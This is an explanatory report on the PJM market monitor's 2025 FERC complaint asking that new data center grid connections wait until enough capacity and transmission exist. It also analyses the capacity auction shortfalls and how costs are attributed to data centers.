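# The PJM Market Monitor's Call to Delay Data Center Grid Connections

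## What the market monitor asked for, and when

PJM Interconnection is the nonprofit company that operates the high-voltage grid and wholesale electricity markets in 13 states and Washington, D.C. About 67 million people live in its territory, which includes the northern Virginia cluster of data centers known as Data Center Alley. On November 25, 2025, PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics ("the Monitor"), filed a complaint with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. The Monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large new data centers only when there is enough generation and transmission to serve them. FERC denied the complaint on March 23, 2026, but the dispute over who should wait for power and who should pay for it continued through the rest of the year.

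### Who decides when a data center wants power

A company planning a data center in Virginia or Ohio normally applies to the local utility, which owns the wires, rather than to PJM. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) fully describes what happens next. The utility studies the request under its own procedures and plans whatever local lines and substations the customer needs. PJM checks that these local projects don't harm the wider network. The utility also notifies PJM of the new demand, which PJM factors into its forecasts, its regional transmission plan and the amount of generating capacity it buys. In *Statement of Stu Bresler for FERC Technical Conference on Colocated Load* (2024), Bresler, a PJM executive, gave much the same account, telling FERC that the local utility has traditionally added new demand to the system once a year.

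The developer of a new power plant, by contrast, applies to PJM itself, joins a queue and goes through three rounds of study. As of June 2026, PJM's tariff, the FERC-approved rules and rates for its service, had no study provisions written for large loads, meaning new customers with very high demand. So in proposing a queue for data centers, the Monitor was asking PJM to add a control where it had never had one.

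State utility commissions oversee retail electricity sales. They approve the rates and contract terms on which a utility sells power to a data center, and they enforce the utility's duty to serve its customers. The Organization of PJM States, or OPSI (2025), defended this authority on behalf of the region's commissions in its *Motion for Acceptance of Late-Filed Answer and Answer*, arguing that the Federal Power Act gives the federal government authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and leaves other sales to the states. Both federal and state authority apply to a data center. It has to connect to a transmission system under FERC's jurisdiction, while the terms of the sale to it are a state matter, as the energy lawyer Matthew Christiansen explained in Bloomberg Law's *PJM Tackling Data Center Demand Requires Federal, State Juggling*. In practice, according to Canary Media,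 states, not PJM, decide which customers can connect to the grids of state-regulated utilities.

The boundary still applied in late 2026. On October 9, FERC rejected most of a later PJM plan for large loads, in part because it intruded on state jurisdiction, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. PJM then proposed in November to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. This proposal would give PJM a much more direct role in connecting data centers than it had when the Monitor filed.

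FERC approves PJM's tariff rather than individual data centers. PJM can propose changes to the tariff under section 205 of the Federal Power Act. Others can file a complaint under section 206, but they must show that the existing rules are unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. FERC can also open a section 206 case on its own initiative.

The Monitor filed a complaint. Its president, Joseph Bowring, does not work for PJM's management and cannot change market rules himself. In *Testimony of Joseph E. Bowring*, Bowring (2024) told Pennsylvania legislators that FERC assigns his office three overlapping functions: reporting, monitoring and market design. Reporting is the most visible. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) cites the part of PJM's tariff that requires such reports.

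### The dates

The market monitor filed its request on November 25, 2025, the date both PJM and OPSI gave in their replies. Bloomberg Law's *Grid Watchdog Wants PJM to Have Authority to Reject Data Centers* (2025) appeared the same day. Many people first heard of the request seven weeks later, in mid-January 2026, when The Wall Street Journal described PJM's supply problems.

- August 18 to November 19, 2025: PJM ran an accelerated round of talks with utilities, power producers, data center companies and others on how to add large loads. The talks produced twelve proposals, one of them the Monitor's, and no agreement.
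- November 25, 2025: The Monitor filed its complaint. Utility Dive noted that this was days after the talks failed and before PJM's board had chosen a plan of its own.
- December 15, 2025: PJM (2025) asked FERC to deny the complaint, calling it an attempt to rule out options that the board was still weighing.
- January 5, 2026: The Monitor published its analysis of the December capacity auction, a date that Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) confirms. It attributed $6.5 billion of the auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, Utility Dive reported.
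- By January 13, 2026: The Wall Street Journal's story was in circulation. Readers were discussing it that day under Slashdot's *America's Biggest Power Grid Operator Has an AI Problem* (2026), and The Independent's *East coast could soon get rolling blackouts during summer* (2026) carried it further.
- January 16, 2026: PJM's board announced its decision, which included a special purchase of new capacity. Bloomberg Law's *Largest US Power Grid Unveils Backup Plan for Reliability* (2026) placed the announcement hours after Trump administration officials had called on PJM to do more.
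- March 23, 2026: FERC denied the complaint. The vote was unanimous, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026), a summary in the files of New York's grid reliability council.

The Monitor timed its complaint deliberately. It told FERC in the complaint that a prompt ruling would make the board's task "significantly more manageable", but the board decided without one.

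### The wording of the request

Monitoring Analytics' 13-page *Complaint of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* asks FERC to find that PJM has the authority to add large new data centers "only when they can be served reliably", in terms of both transmission and capacity, and to direct PJM to write this into its tariff. It also asks FERC to find it unjust and unreasonable that PJM has neither clarified nor enforced its existing rules, leaving customers without protection for the reliability and cost of their power.

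In the first request, "has the authority to add only when" can mean either that PJM is allowed to make a data center wait or that PJM is forbidden to connect one it cannot serve. Under the first reading, PJM could still choose never to refuse a data center. The Monitor argued for both readings. It wrote that PJM has the authority to create a load queue (its name for the waiting line), and also that no rule authorizes PJM to provide new service it knows to be unreliable. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) treats the issue as a power to deny service, whereas Utility Dive wrote that the Monitor wanted FERC to tell PJM it "can only add" data centers it can serve.

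The Monitor also argued that even if it had misread PJM's current powers, PJM needed more explicit rules to remove the confusion. In its reply, PJM cited this language to argue that the filing was really a petition for a declaratory order, which asks FERC to settle an uncertain point of law, and not a complaint about anything PJM had done.

Shorter descriptions of the request soon became common. Newser's *AI Data Centers Strain Nation's Largest Power Grid* (2026) reported that the Monitor had urged regulators to "block new data centers" if necessary until there was enough power and transmission. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, later called the idea a "temporary moratorium". A moratorium usually stops everyone for a set period, but the Monitor's version had no end date and would have let each data center connect when there was enough supply for it. It also allowed for faster connections,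 though Monitoring Analytics (2025) said in a memo written a month before the complaint that data centers wanting one should have to bring their own new generation. "Moratorium" is still a reasonable word, because in a year when PJM has no capacity to spare, a developer without a power plant would have to wait until somebody built one. It is hard to say how many developers this would affect because, as OPSI pointed out, the complaint sets no size threshold.

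### What "enough capacity" means

Capacity is a commitment to be available when demand peaks, made by a power plant or by a customer that can cut its electricity use. It differs from energy, which is the electricity a plant generates from hour to hour. A plant may earn capacity payments all year and hardly run.

Suppose demand on a grid is expected to peak at 1,000 megawatts (MW) in the coming year. The grid has 800 MW of gas plants and 400 MW of nuclear plants, or 1,200 MW in all. The extra 200 MW, or 20% of the forecast peak, is the reserve margin, which is needed because plants break down and forecasts can be wrong. Planners simulate many combinations of weather and breakdowns to find the margin at which supply would fall short on no more than about one day in ten years. The American Public Power Association describes PJM's target in these terms. The standard counts only shortages of generation,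 not outages caused by problems such as a tree falling on a local line.

Suppose 20% is exactly what this grid needs. The plants' rated output still overstates what the grid can rely on, so PJM would credit each plant with only part of its rating, called its accredited capacity. If gas plants count at 80% and nuclear plants at 95%, the grid has 640 MW of accredited capacity from gas and 380 MW from nuclear, for a total of 1,020 MW. Since the grid has exactly what it needs, that total is also its requirement.

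Now a 100 MW data center connects, raising the peak to 1,100 MW. With the 20% margin, the grid needs 1,320 MW of plants, or 1,122 MW of accredited capacity at the same mix. It has 1,020 MW accredited, so it is 102 MW short. New gas plants with a combined rating of about 128 MW would close the gap. A solar farm accredited at 10% would have to be rated at 1,020 MW, close to the 1,200 MW rating of all the existing plants combined.

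In the meantime, the grid's 1,200 MW of plants can still meet 1,100 MW of demand on an ordinary day. But if 150 MW of plants fail during the worst heat wave of the summer, the grid will be 50 MW short, whereas before the data center arrived it would have had 50 MW to spare. Unless the grid can import power, some customers will then have to use less. Ordering a customer to reduce or stop its use of grid power in such a shortage is called curtailment. A large part of the parties' dispute was whether the data center or its neighbors should lose those 50 MW.

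PJM buys most of its capacity in an auction for a delivery year that runs from June 1 to May 31. Plant owners offer capacity at a price, and PJM sets out how much it will buy at each price. All the capacity that clears in an area generally earns the same price, so one new customer can raise everyone's bill. If the data center pushes the invented grid's price from $100 to $300 per megawatt-day, the yearly cost of the same 1,020 MW rises from about $37 million to about $112 million, and the existing customers pay most of the increase. Real prices have risen more, from $28.92 for 2024/2025 to $333.44 for 2027/2028, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

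A price collar, a temporary minimum and maximum, held the later figure down. It came from a settlement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, who had complained in December 2024 that the maximum price was too high. The Monitor calculated that without the collar the 2026/2027 auction would have cost $19.3 billion, 19.7% more than it did. When the Monitor filed its complaint, the collar covered only the 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 delivery years. It was due to lapse before the 2028/2029 auction, then scheduled for June 2026, and the Monitor warned that the cost of data center growth would rise significantly when it lapsed. FERC accepted a two-year extension in April 2026.

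### The argument, premise by premise

In the complaint the Monitor calls its logic simple. Laid out in order, it has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Supply is short. PJM missed its reliability target in the auction for 2026/2027 and again in the capacity actually available on June 1, 2025. The Monitor put the gap at around 200 MW in each case and called it relatively small.
2. Data centers are the cause. Without their growth, actual and forecast, PJM would not have had the same tight supply or the same high prices.
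3. Service means reliable service. A utility or grid operator has not met its obligation to serve a customer by running a wire to the site. It needs adequate transmission, enough capacity to meet the customer's demand, and a reserve margin on top.
4. PJM may refuse what it cannot serve. The Monitor derived this power from PJM's existing agreements on capacity and transmission planning. It also cited Order No. 2000, in which FERC gave regional grid operators sole authority to "approve or deny all requests for transmission service".
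5. Curtailment is no substitute. A plan to connect data centers now and cut them off in a shortage concedes that PJM cannot serve them reliably. Besides, the Monitor wrote, PJM has neither the authority nor the capability to order or enforce such cuts.
6. Therefore new data centers must wait until there is generation and transmission to serve them.

The case for delaying connections does not depend on the claim that data centers caused the shortage, because a grid with no spare capacity cannot supply a new steel mill either. The Monitor needed that claim to explain why only data centers should wait, since the system's rules forbid undue discrimination among customers.

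Much more depends on the definition of service. If a data center can agree to take power only when there is some to spare, PJM can serve it today without waiting for a new power plant. The Monitor called its own definition the only logical one, which is a strong claim given that the parties were free to settle the matter by contract. But the Monitor also objects to curtailment on practical grounds, because a promise to cut off a data center in an emergency does little for its neighbors if nobody can enforce it.

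PJM's duty to keep the grid reliable does not by itself give it a right to turn customers away, because PJM might also meet that duty by buying more capacity. The complaint contains no argument that PJM could not do this in time.

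## Is there too little generation?

The evidence for the Monitor's premise that PJM has too little generation was thin when it filed its complaint in November 2025 and much stronger three weeks later. At the time of filing, the Monitor could cite a shortfall of about 200 MW on a system that needs nearly 150,000 MW, and PJM calculated no shortfall. On December 17, PJM (2025) released the results of its auction for 2027/2028, which fell more than 6,500 MW short. The next auction, in July 2026, fell short by slightly more.

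| Delivery year | 2026/2027 | 2027/2028 | 2028/2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of results | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Price per megawatt-day | $329.17 | $333.44 | $325.00 |
| Accredited capacity required | 146,105 MW | 152,400 MW | 156,013 MW |
| Accredited capacity secured | 146,244 MW | 145,777 MW | 149,182 MW |
| Difference | 139 MW above | 6,623 MW below | 6,831 MW below |
| Reserve margin | 18.9% | 14.8% | 14.7% |

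### Two ways of counting

Most utilities in PJM rely on the auction for capacity, but some supply their own. The Monitor's figure for 2026/2027 covers only the auction, in which PJM wanted 134,519.5 MW and bought 134,310.8 MW, 208.7 MW too little. PJM also counts the self-supplying utilities, which had 347.7 MW to spare, according to Energy Central's *PJM's latest capacity auction*. Including them brings the total to the 146,244 MW that PJM (2025) announced in July, 139 MW above the requirement.

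PJM's count is probably the better guide to whether the region had enough plants, because a spare plant can help in an emergency no matter who owns it. The amounts are tiny by either count, and the Monitor's gap is less than 0.2% of what PJM set out to buy.

For 2027/2028 the two counts nearly agree. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) initially put the shortfall at 6,623 MW, while the Monitor put it at 6,516.6 MW. The difference is about 106.5 MW of demand from customers who have committed to use less power when prices are high. PJM later subtracted this amount from its requirement and revised the shortfall to 6,517 MW.

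### From a shortfall to an outage

PJM set its capacity requirement for 2027/2028 at 152,400 MW. This was 92.6% of forecast peak demand, which implies a peak of about 164,600 MW. The requirement can be lower than the peak because PJM states it in accredited megawatts, and it credits plants with only about 77% of their rated output on average. A 20% reserve margin over that peak would require about 197,500 MW of rated capacity. PJM calculated that it was 8,526 MW short of this, or 5.2% of the peak, which left a margin of 14.8%.

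A smaller margin makes an outage more likely because it takes fewer breakdowns to cause one. For example, a grid with a peak demand of 1,000 MW and 24 plants of 50 MW each has a 20% margin. It runs short if at least five plants are out of order at the peak. If each plant has a 5% chance of being out, independently of the others, the probability of a shortage is about 0.6%. Without one of the plants, the margin is 15%, four failures are enough to cause a shortage, and the probability rises to about 2.6%.

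These percentages don't apply to PJM, because it has far more plants and they don't fail independently. A deep freeze can disable many gas plants at once. PJM's auction report gives no probability of a shortage at a margin of 14.8%.

The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission hired the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics to model a range of supply and demand scenarios over the next decade. In the worst case, PJM would expect more than 13 days with outages every year, over 100 times its standard, according to *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026). This scenario does not describe the 2027/2028 delivery year.

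After the July 2026 auction, PJM (2026) wrote that falling short of the target means "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk", not necessarily a failure to serve customers. Even at 14.8%, PJM would have about 24,000 MW more rated capacity than its forecast peak, although solar farms can supply little of their rated capacity on a winter morning. PJM would run short only if many plants failed when demand was very high.

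Meeting the target does not remove the risk either. On July 2, 2026, a heat wave threatened to push demand above the 2006 record of 165,563 MW, even though PJM had counted enough capacity for that delivery year. DiGangi (2026) reports in *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* that PJM had obtained approval to curtail data centers and other large loads "as a last resort".

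### Why supply did not keep up

Between the auctions for 2026/2027 and 2027/2028, PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by about 5,250 MW. Nearly all of the increase, about 5,100 MW, came from data centers. Monitoring Analytics counted 11,993 MW of data center demand in the first forecast and 17,071 MW in the second. Serving the new demand would have taken about 4,900 MW of accredited capacity. New plants and upgrades to existing ones added 774 MW, roughly a sixth of that.

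Demand growth explains only part of the shortfall. PJM also raised its target reserve margin from 19.1% to 20%. This increase and a small change in how PJM converts rated capacity into accredited capacity added about 1,500 MW to the requirement. If PJM had kept the old ratio of capacity to peak demand, it would still have been about 5,100 MW short.

PJM's tariff requires an investigation when the reserve margin is more than one percentage point below the target. The resulting report, PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (February 2026), attributes the shortfall to a "transition gap" in which data centers arrived faster than anyone could build plants to serve them.

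The region had used up its surplus generation before the data centers came. Owners retired about 54 GW (54,000 MW) between 2011 and 2023, roughly the capacity of the whole New York grid. Demand was flat in those years, and efficient new gas plants replaced much of the old coal capacity, so the retirements seemed manageable until PJM's demand forecasts began to climb in 2024.

New plants now take much longer to build. Developers used to wait about 18 months for gas turbines and the large transformers that connect a plant to the grid. PJM says they now wait three to four years, and that the schedule for a typical gas plant has grown from 24 months to 44. PJM held the 2027/2028 auction only about 18 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or more. A developer who saw the high price in December 2025 and immediately ordered a turbine could not have had a new gas plant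 running by June 2027. A very large data center, by contrast, can be ready for power in 12 to 18 months.

Many projects also stall after PJM has approved them. Since 2020, developers have terminated connection agreements for about 24 GW of projects, including 13.5 GW of gas plants. The gas plants alone would probably have covered the 2027/2028 shortfall if they had all been running. Developers of about 57 GW of other projects have signed agreements or received offers from PJM and are free to build, but many have slowed or stopped. Permits are a common reason, accounting for 29% of the changes to construction milestones that PJM has recorded since 2023. PJM also cites a finding by Columbia University's Sabin Center that local opposition and siting rules contribute to the cancellation of at least 30% of large wind and solar projects.

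PJM has an interest in this account because critics have long blamed its slow queue for the lack of new plants. It argues that its reforms have fixed the queue and that the delays now come later. This may be true of future projects, but PJM also acknowledges that a plant due to open by June 2027 had probably applied between 2015 and 2021, under the old process. Its queue therefore helped determine how much new supply was available for the auction it was investigating.

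The State of New Jersey found that uncertainty over data center growth, and over PJM's plans to change the capacity market, makes new plants unappealing to investors. A gas plant needs years of revenue to repay its cost, and its owner can't be sure that data centers will still need its power or that the capacity auction will still work the same way.

### The July 2026 auction

The auction for 2028/2029 showed little improvement. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), PJM bought 138,318 MW, and self-supplying utilities provided another 10,864 MW. The price was $325 per megawatt-day in every area, the highest the price collar allowed and 2.5% less than in December. The total value was again $16.4 billion. In an email to Utility Dive, Bowring attributed $6.3 billion of this to data centers. The reserve margin was 14.7% across the region, or 14.4% without the self-supplying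 utilities, against a target of 20%.

PJM bought about 3,700 MW more accredited capacity than it had in December, yet it got no closer to its target. New plants and upgrades contributed only 525 MW. Most of the increase came from giving existing plants, especially gas plants, more credit and from owners offering plants they had previously kept out. Meanwhile, the requirement rose from 92.6% to 94% of forecast peak demand, and the forecast rose by about 1,400 MW.

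If the price collar had kept existing plants out of the auction, the shortage would be partly a result of the price. PJM tested this by rerunning both auctions without the collar, using owners' actual offers. For 2027/2028, the price rose to about $530 and PJM secured roughly 800 MW more. For 2028/2029, the price rose to about $555 in most of the region and the total value of the capacity rose by $13.3 billion, but PJM secured only 77 MW more because almost no offered capacity was left to buy. PJM cautions that owners might have made different offers without a collar, and a high price that lasted for years might bring in new plants. It also suspects that the collar led some owners to seek better prices in neighboring regions.

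Transmission congestion can raise prices in one area even when the region has plenty of plants, because the lines into that area are full and cheaper power cannot reach it. In the last two auctions, however, the whole region was short of capacity, so better lines between its areas would not have closed the gap. There are local limits too, but the price collar kept them from showing up in auction prices. In the 2028/2029 simulation without the collar, northern Illinois cleared at about $777, well above the rest of the region. Delayed transmission projects had also reduced how much capacity Virginia and parts of the mid-Atlantic could count on importing.

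Higher energy prices aren't proof of a power plant shortage either. The Monitor's *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (Monitoring Analytics, 2026) reports that the average wholesale energy price rose by $16.99 per megawatt-hour in 2025, or about 50%. Fuel and other consumables accounted for $9.94 of the increase, and penalty prices for overloaded transmission lines accounted for $2.64. Only $0.83 came from extra charges applied when operating reserves run low.

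### Plants that PJM may have undercounted

When PJM (2025) asked its members about the 2027/2028 auction result, one said PJM should consider how accreditation had contributed to a "perceived shortfall". Accreditation does make a large difference. For that auction, PJM required customers who are paid to reduce their electricity use to be available all year. Mainly because of this requirement, it raised their credit from 69% to 92%. They offered slightly less reduction than the year before, but their accredited capacity rose by almost 1,800 MW.

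In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimated that errors in PJM's version cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to its own version of the model. PJM says its current accreditation method reduced measured supply by about 2,600 MW when it took effect, but only because the old method had overstated what plants could deliver. The consultancy E3 reviewed the method and supported it. Even if PJM were wrong about all 2,600 MW, the error would account for less than half of the 2027/2028 shortfall.

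Another member asked why some owners had not offered plants that the rules required them to offer. These plants had 809 MW of accredited capacity in the 2027/2028 auction. Even with them and the 810 MW that did not clear under the maximum price, PJM would have been about 5,000 MW short.

Some old plants may also stay open longer than planned. PJM's *Letter From the Board* said higher prices appeared to have persuaded owners to withdraw retirement plans, upgrade plants and revive closed ones. This could help quickly because the plants already exist, but so far it has not been enough to keep coal capacity from falling. PJM secured 2,941 MW less coal capacity in July 2026 than in December, mainly because of retirements and conversions to gas. Converted plants still supply power, so the region's total loss was smaller.

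### Whether the demand will arrive

The shortfall also depends on a forecast that includes unbuilt data centers. PJM relies on what utilities report, and a developer may approach several utilities about the same project or ask for more power than it will use. PJM acknowledged in *Planning*, part of its 2025 annual report, that it needs better information to avoid counting projects twice.

The 2027/2028 shortfall would disappear only if the forecast peak were about 7,150 MW too high, an error of 4.3%. Within a month of the auction, PJM's January 2026 forecast lowered the summer 2027 peak by about 4 GW, more than half of that amount, and cut the expected shortfall to about 2.6 GW, according to PA Environment Daily (2026). PJM's reasons included weaker expectations for electric vehicles and the economy, and stricter vetting of data center requests.

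The revision weakens the December result as evidence, but it does not account for the July result. PJM had also cut its summer 2028 forecast by 4.4 GW before the July auction, and the auction still fell 6,831 MW short.

Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* reported that PJM's January forecast is lower than the previous one through 2032. Over the longer term, though, PJM now expects summer peaks to grow by 3.6% a year, up from 3.1% in the previous forecast, and reach about 222 GW in 2036. PJM expects winter peaks to grow faster than summer ones over the next 20 years, which makes solar farms less useful for closing the gap.

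PJM can correct some forecasting mistakes before a delivery year begins. It holds smaller follow-up auctions, which the PJM Power Providers Group (2026), a trade association of power producers, describes as a chance to "true up" the forecast. The group accepts that too high a forecast can cost consumers money unnecessarily and that too low a forecast puts reliability at risk. The Monitor is less reassured by later corrections because it regards the price increases from the main auctions as irreversible.

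The forecast may soon fall again. In September 2026, twelve utilities presented their latest large-load requests to PJM, which was reviewing them under new guidelines on how likely each project is to be built (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*). By early November, utilities had lowered their forecasts so far that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated PJM's planned backstop procurement could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Later that month, the Monitor and state ratepayer advocates urged PJM to delay its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

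PJM will publish its next forecast in January 2027, according to the schedule presented with its *Manual 19* (2026). If PJM adopts the utilities' lower figures, much of the calculated shortfall from the July auction could disappear even if no new plants are built. But the utilities may only have moved some projects to later years, in which case the region will still need the capacity.

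## How much of the shortage and its cost is due to data centers

The four capacity auctions that PJM held from July 2024 to July 2026 cost $63.6 billion, and Monitoring Analytics attributes $29.4 billion of this, or 46%, to data centers. PJM was 6,517 MW short for 2027/2028, and its forecast for that year included 17,071 MW of data center demand. Serving that demand would take about 15,800 MW of accredited capacity, so without data centers PJM would have had roughly 9,300 MW to spare.

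Both calculations assume that the supply of power plants would have been the same without data centers. They show that data centers made a large difference, but more power plants would also have prevented the shortage.

### How the Monitor calculates the cost

The Monitor takes data center demand out of PJM's forecast, reruns the auction with the smaller requirement, and subtracts the simulated bill from the actual one. Everything else stays the same, including the plants, their accreditation and the prices their owners asked.

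It does this once for all data centers and once for forecast growth only. PJM bases its forecast on electricity use that already includes existing data centers, then adds the expected growth. This growth includes expansion at existing data centers, according to the American Public Power Association, although news reports often describe it as unbuilt data centers.

A small change in demand can have a large effect on the bill because the grid already needs nearly all its plants. Suppose plant owners on a hypothetical grid offer 130,000 MW at $50 per megawatt-day or less, another 3,000 MW at $100, 2,000 MW at $200 and 1,000 MW at $400. If the grid needs 132,000 MW, the most expensive capacity it buys costs $100 per megawatt-day. Every plant it buys from is paid that price, and the annual bill is $4.8 billion.

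If data centers then add 3,500 MW of demand, the grid has to buy capacity from some of the $400 plants, and the bill rises to $19.8 billion. The bill quadruples even though demand grows by less than 3%. Only about $0.5 billion of the increase pays for the extra 3,500 MW. The other $14.5 billion comes from paying a higher price for the 132,000 MW that the grid needed anyway.

PJM and the Monitor agree on this mechanism. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) describes demand for capacity as "almost entirely inelastic". Buyers can hardly buy less when the price rises because the rules require them to cover their share. Replying to an earlier part of that analysis, PJM (2024) wrote that even small shifts in supply or demand can have "outsized impacts on clearing prices".

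A price collar changes both the bill with data centers and the bill without them. Suppose the invented grid has a minimum price of $175 and a maximum of $325, close to the limits in PJM's settlement with Governor Shapiro. With the data centers, the grid can't buy the $400 plants, so it ends up 500 MW short and pays $325 for the capacity it does buy, for a total of $16.0 billion. Without them, the price would have been $100, but the minimum raises it to $175, and the total is $8.4 billion. The data centers therefore add $7.6 billion, about half as much as they did without the collar.

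### The 2026/2027 auction

In the complaint, Monitoring Analytics calculated that data centers added $7.27 billion, or 82.1%, to the cost of the 2026/2027 auction. Without the collar, they would have added $14.19 billion, or 278%. Subtracting these amounts from the totals gives the cost without data centers in each case.

| 2026/2027 auction, $ billion | With the collar | Without the collar |
|---|---|---|
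| Bill with data centers | 16.12 | 19.29 |
| Bill without data centers | 8.85 | 5.10 |
| Added by data centers | 7.27 | 14.19 |

The maximum price cut the actual bill by $3.17 billion. The minimum price raised the simulated bill by $3.75 billion, which is more than half of the gap between the Monitor's two estimates, though it did not change what anyone paid. The $7.27 billion estimate is the better measure of what data centers added to customers' costs under the rules in force, since the $14.19 billion estimate is for a market without price limits.

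The percentages are also easy to confuse, because an 82.1% increase over the bill without data centers is the same amount of money as 45% of the actual bill.

### Four auctions

| Delivery year | Existing data centers (MW) | Forecast growth (MW) | Auction cost | Attributed to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 3,273 | 4,654 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% |
| 2026/2027 | 4,101 | 7,892 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
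| 2027/2028 | 4,053 | 13,018 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/2029 | 5,034 | 16,436 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Data center demand in the forecast nearly tripled over these auctions, while the cost attributed to it fell by a third, mainly because of the collar. The collar did not apply to the 2025/2026 auction, but it has since kept each auction's cost near $16 billion, regardless of the size of PJM's shortage. Without it, the 2027/2028 auction would have cost $26.3 billion, according to Monitoring Analytics.

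Meanwhile, the simulated bill without data centers rose from about $5.4 billion to $10.1 billion. The minimum price explains much of this increase but not all of it, because the simulated bill for 2027/2028 implies an average price of about $200 per megawatt-day, which is above the minimum. The market was therefore getting tighter for reasons other than data centers, probably including PJM's higher reserve target.

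In its January 5, 2026 report on the 2027/2028 auction, the Monitor attributed $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion to data centers that were not yet built, Utility Dive reported. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) put the increase at 61% for forecast data centers and 4% for existing ones. The Monitor attributed $21.3 billion of the three auctions' $47 billion total cost to forecast growth, but the *Watchdog* headline attributed the full $47 billion to unbuilt data centers.

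The small figure for existing data centers is partly a result of the method. If PJM had removed only the 4,053 MW of existing data centers, it would still have been about 2,800 MW short and the price would have stayed at the maximum. Removing any other 4,000 MW of customers would have had the same result. Existing data centers made more difference in the 2025/2026 auction, which had no price collar. Forecast growth alone raised that auction's cost by 115%, according to figures RTO Insider published. That leaves roughly $1.5 billion attributable to existing data centers.

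### Why another estimate is about 9%

The Monitor has also published a much lower percentage for data centers' share of the cost of wholesale power. In the first half of 2026, a megawatt-hour cost $114.50 in PJM, and data centers accounted for $11.11 of that, or 9.7%, according to Monitoring Analytics. Utility Dive (2026) reported a share of 9% through July.

The 46% is a share of capacity costs alone, while the 9.7% is a share of all wholesale costs, most of which are for energy. Data centers accounted for $11.11 of the $19.61 per megawatt-hour that capacity cost in the first half of the year, or about 57%. At PJM's level of demand, the $11.11 comes to about $4.5 billion in six months, which is consistent with the auction figures.

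The two measures also cover different years. Customers pay for capacity during the delivery year, so the capacity costs for January through May 2026 came from the 2025/2026 auction, and those for June came from the next one. Customers will not start paying for the two most recent auctions until June 2027 and June 2028. High power prices in January also lowered the percentage, as wholesale power cost $191 per megawatt-hour that month, compared with $85 to $92 from March to June.

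Neither measure includes data centers' effect on energy prices or transmission costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that PJM customers will pay about $4.4 billion for data center transmission projects approved in 2024, Utility Dive reported. That estimate is independent of the Monitor, but it covers transmission rather than capacity. The capacity figures quoted by the press, state officials and trade groups generally come from the Monitor.

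Capacity cost $13.09 per megawatt-hour in 2025, more than triple the unusually low $3.61 of 2024 but about the same as in 2010 ($14.04) and 2018 ($13.95) before adjusting for inflation. It cost more per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026 than in any full year since at least 2001.

Household bills don't follow auction prices exactly, because some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts for capacity, and credits can offset an increase. When the 2026/2027 auction set a record price, Maryland's consumer advocate expected slightly higher costs for many households but possibly slightly lower bills for Baltimore Gas and Electric customers, according to *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices* (2025).

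### Whether data centers are to blame

The Monitor's claim about demand growth is well supported. PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by 12,000 to 13,000 MW between the auctions for 2025/2026 and 2028/2029. Forecast data center demand rose by about 13,500 MW, so forecast demand from everything else fell slightly.

Most of the jump in prices came in the 2025/2026 auction, and its cause is harder to identify. The regional price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day, although PJM's forecast peak grew by only 3,243 MW, according to PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Presentation* (2024). PJM also raised its target reserve margin from 14.7% to 17.8% and introduced a new accreditation method. Even without data centers, the Monitor's simulated bill equals more than $100 per megawatt-day, over three times the previous year's price. The two years aren't strictly comparable because of the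 new accreditation method, but data centers clearly weren't the only cause.

In October 2024, the Monitor itself blamed other causes, calculating that three market rules had together added $7.63 billion to the cost of the 2025/2026 auction. One let owners of wind, solar and storage projects keep them out of the auction. Another excluded two plants near Baltimore that were staying open for reliability. The third credited gas plants based on their summer output, although they can produce more in winter.

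This $7.63 billion and the $9.33 billion that the Monitor later attributed to data centers add up to about $17 billion, more than the whole auction cost. Both estimates can be right because removing either the data centers or the rules would have lowered the same high price. The Monitor acknowledged that the results of its individual scenarios are "not strictly additive", so the 46% attributed to data centers does not mean that everything else accounts for 54%.

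PJM accepted the results of the Monitor's first simulations in 2024 but objected to the Monitor's conclusions. The Monitor had found that changes in accreditation raised revenue by 49.1%. PJM replied that these changes, together with others in how it models risk, accounted for less than 20% of the decline in spare capacity. It also calculated that the auction would have cost $20.8 billion under the Monitor's own earlier recommendations. PJM was defending its rules, but its argument also applies to data centers, because in a tight market a cause can affect the bill much more than it affects the balance of supply and demand.

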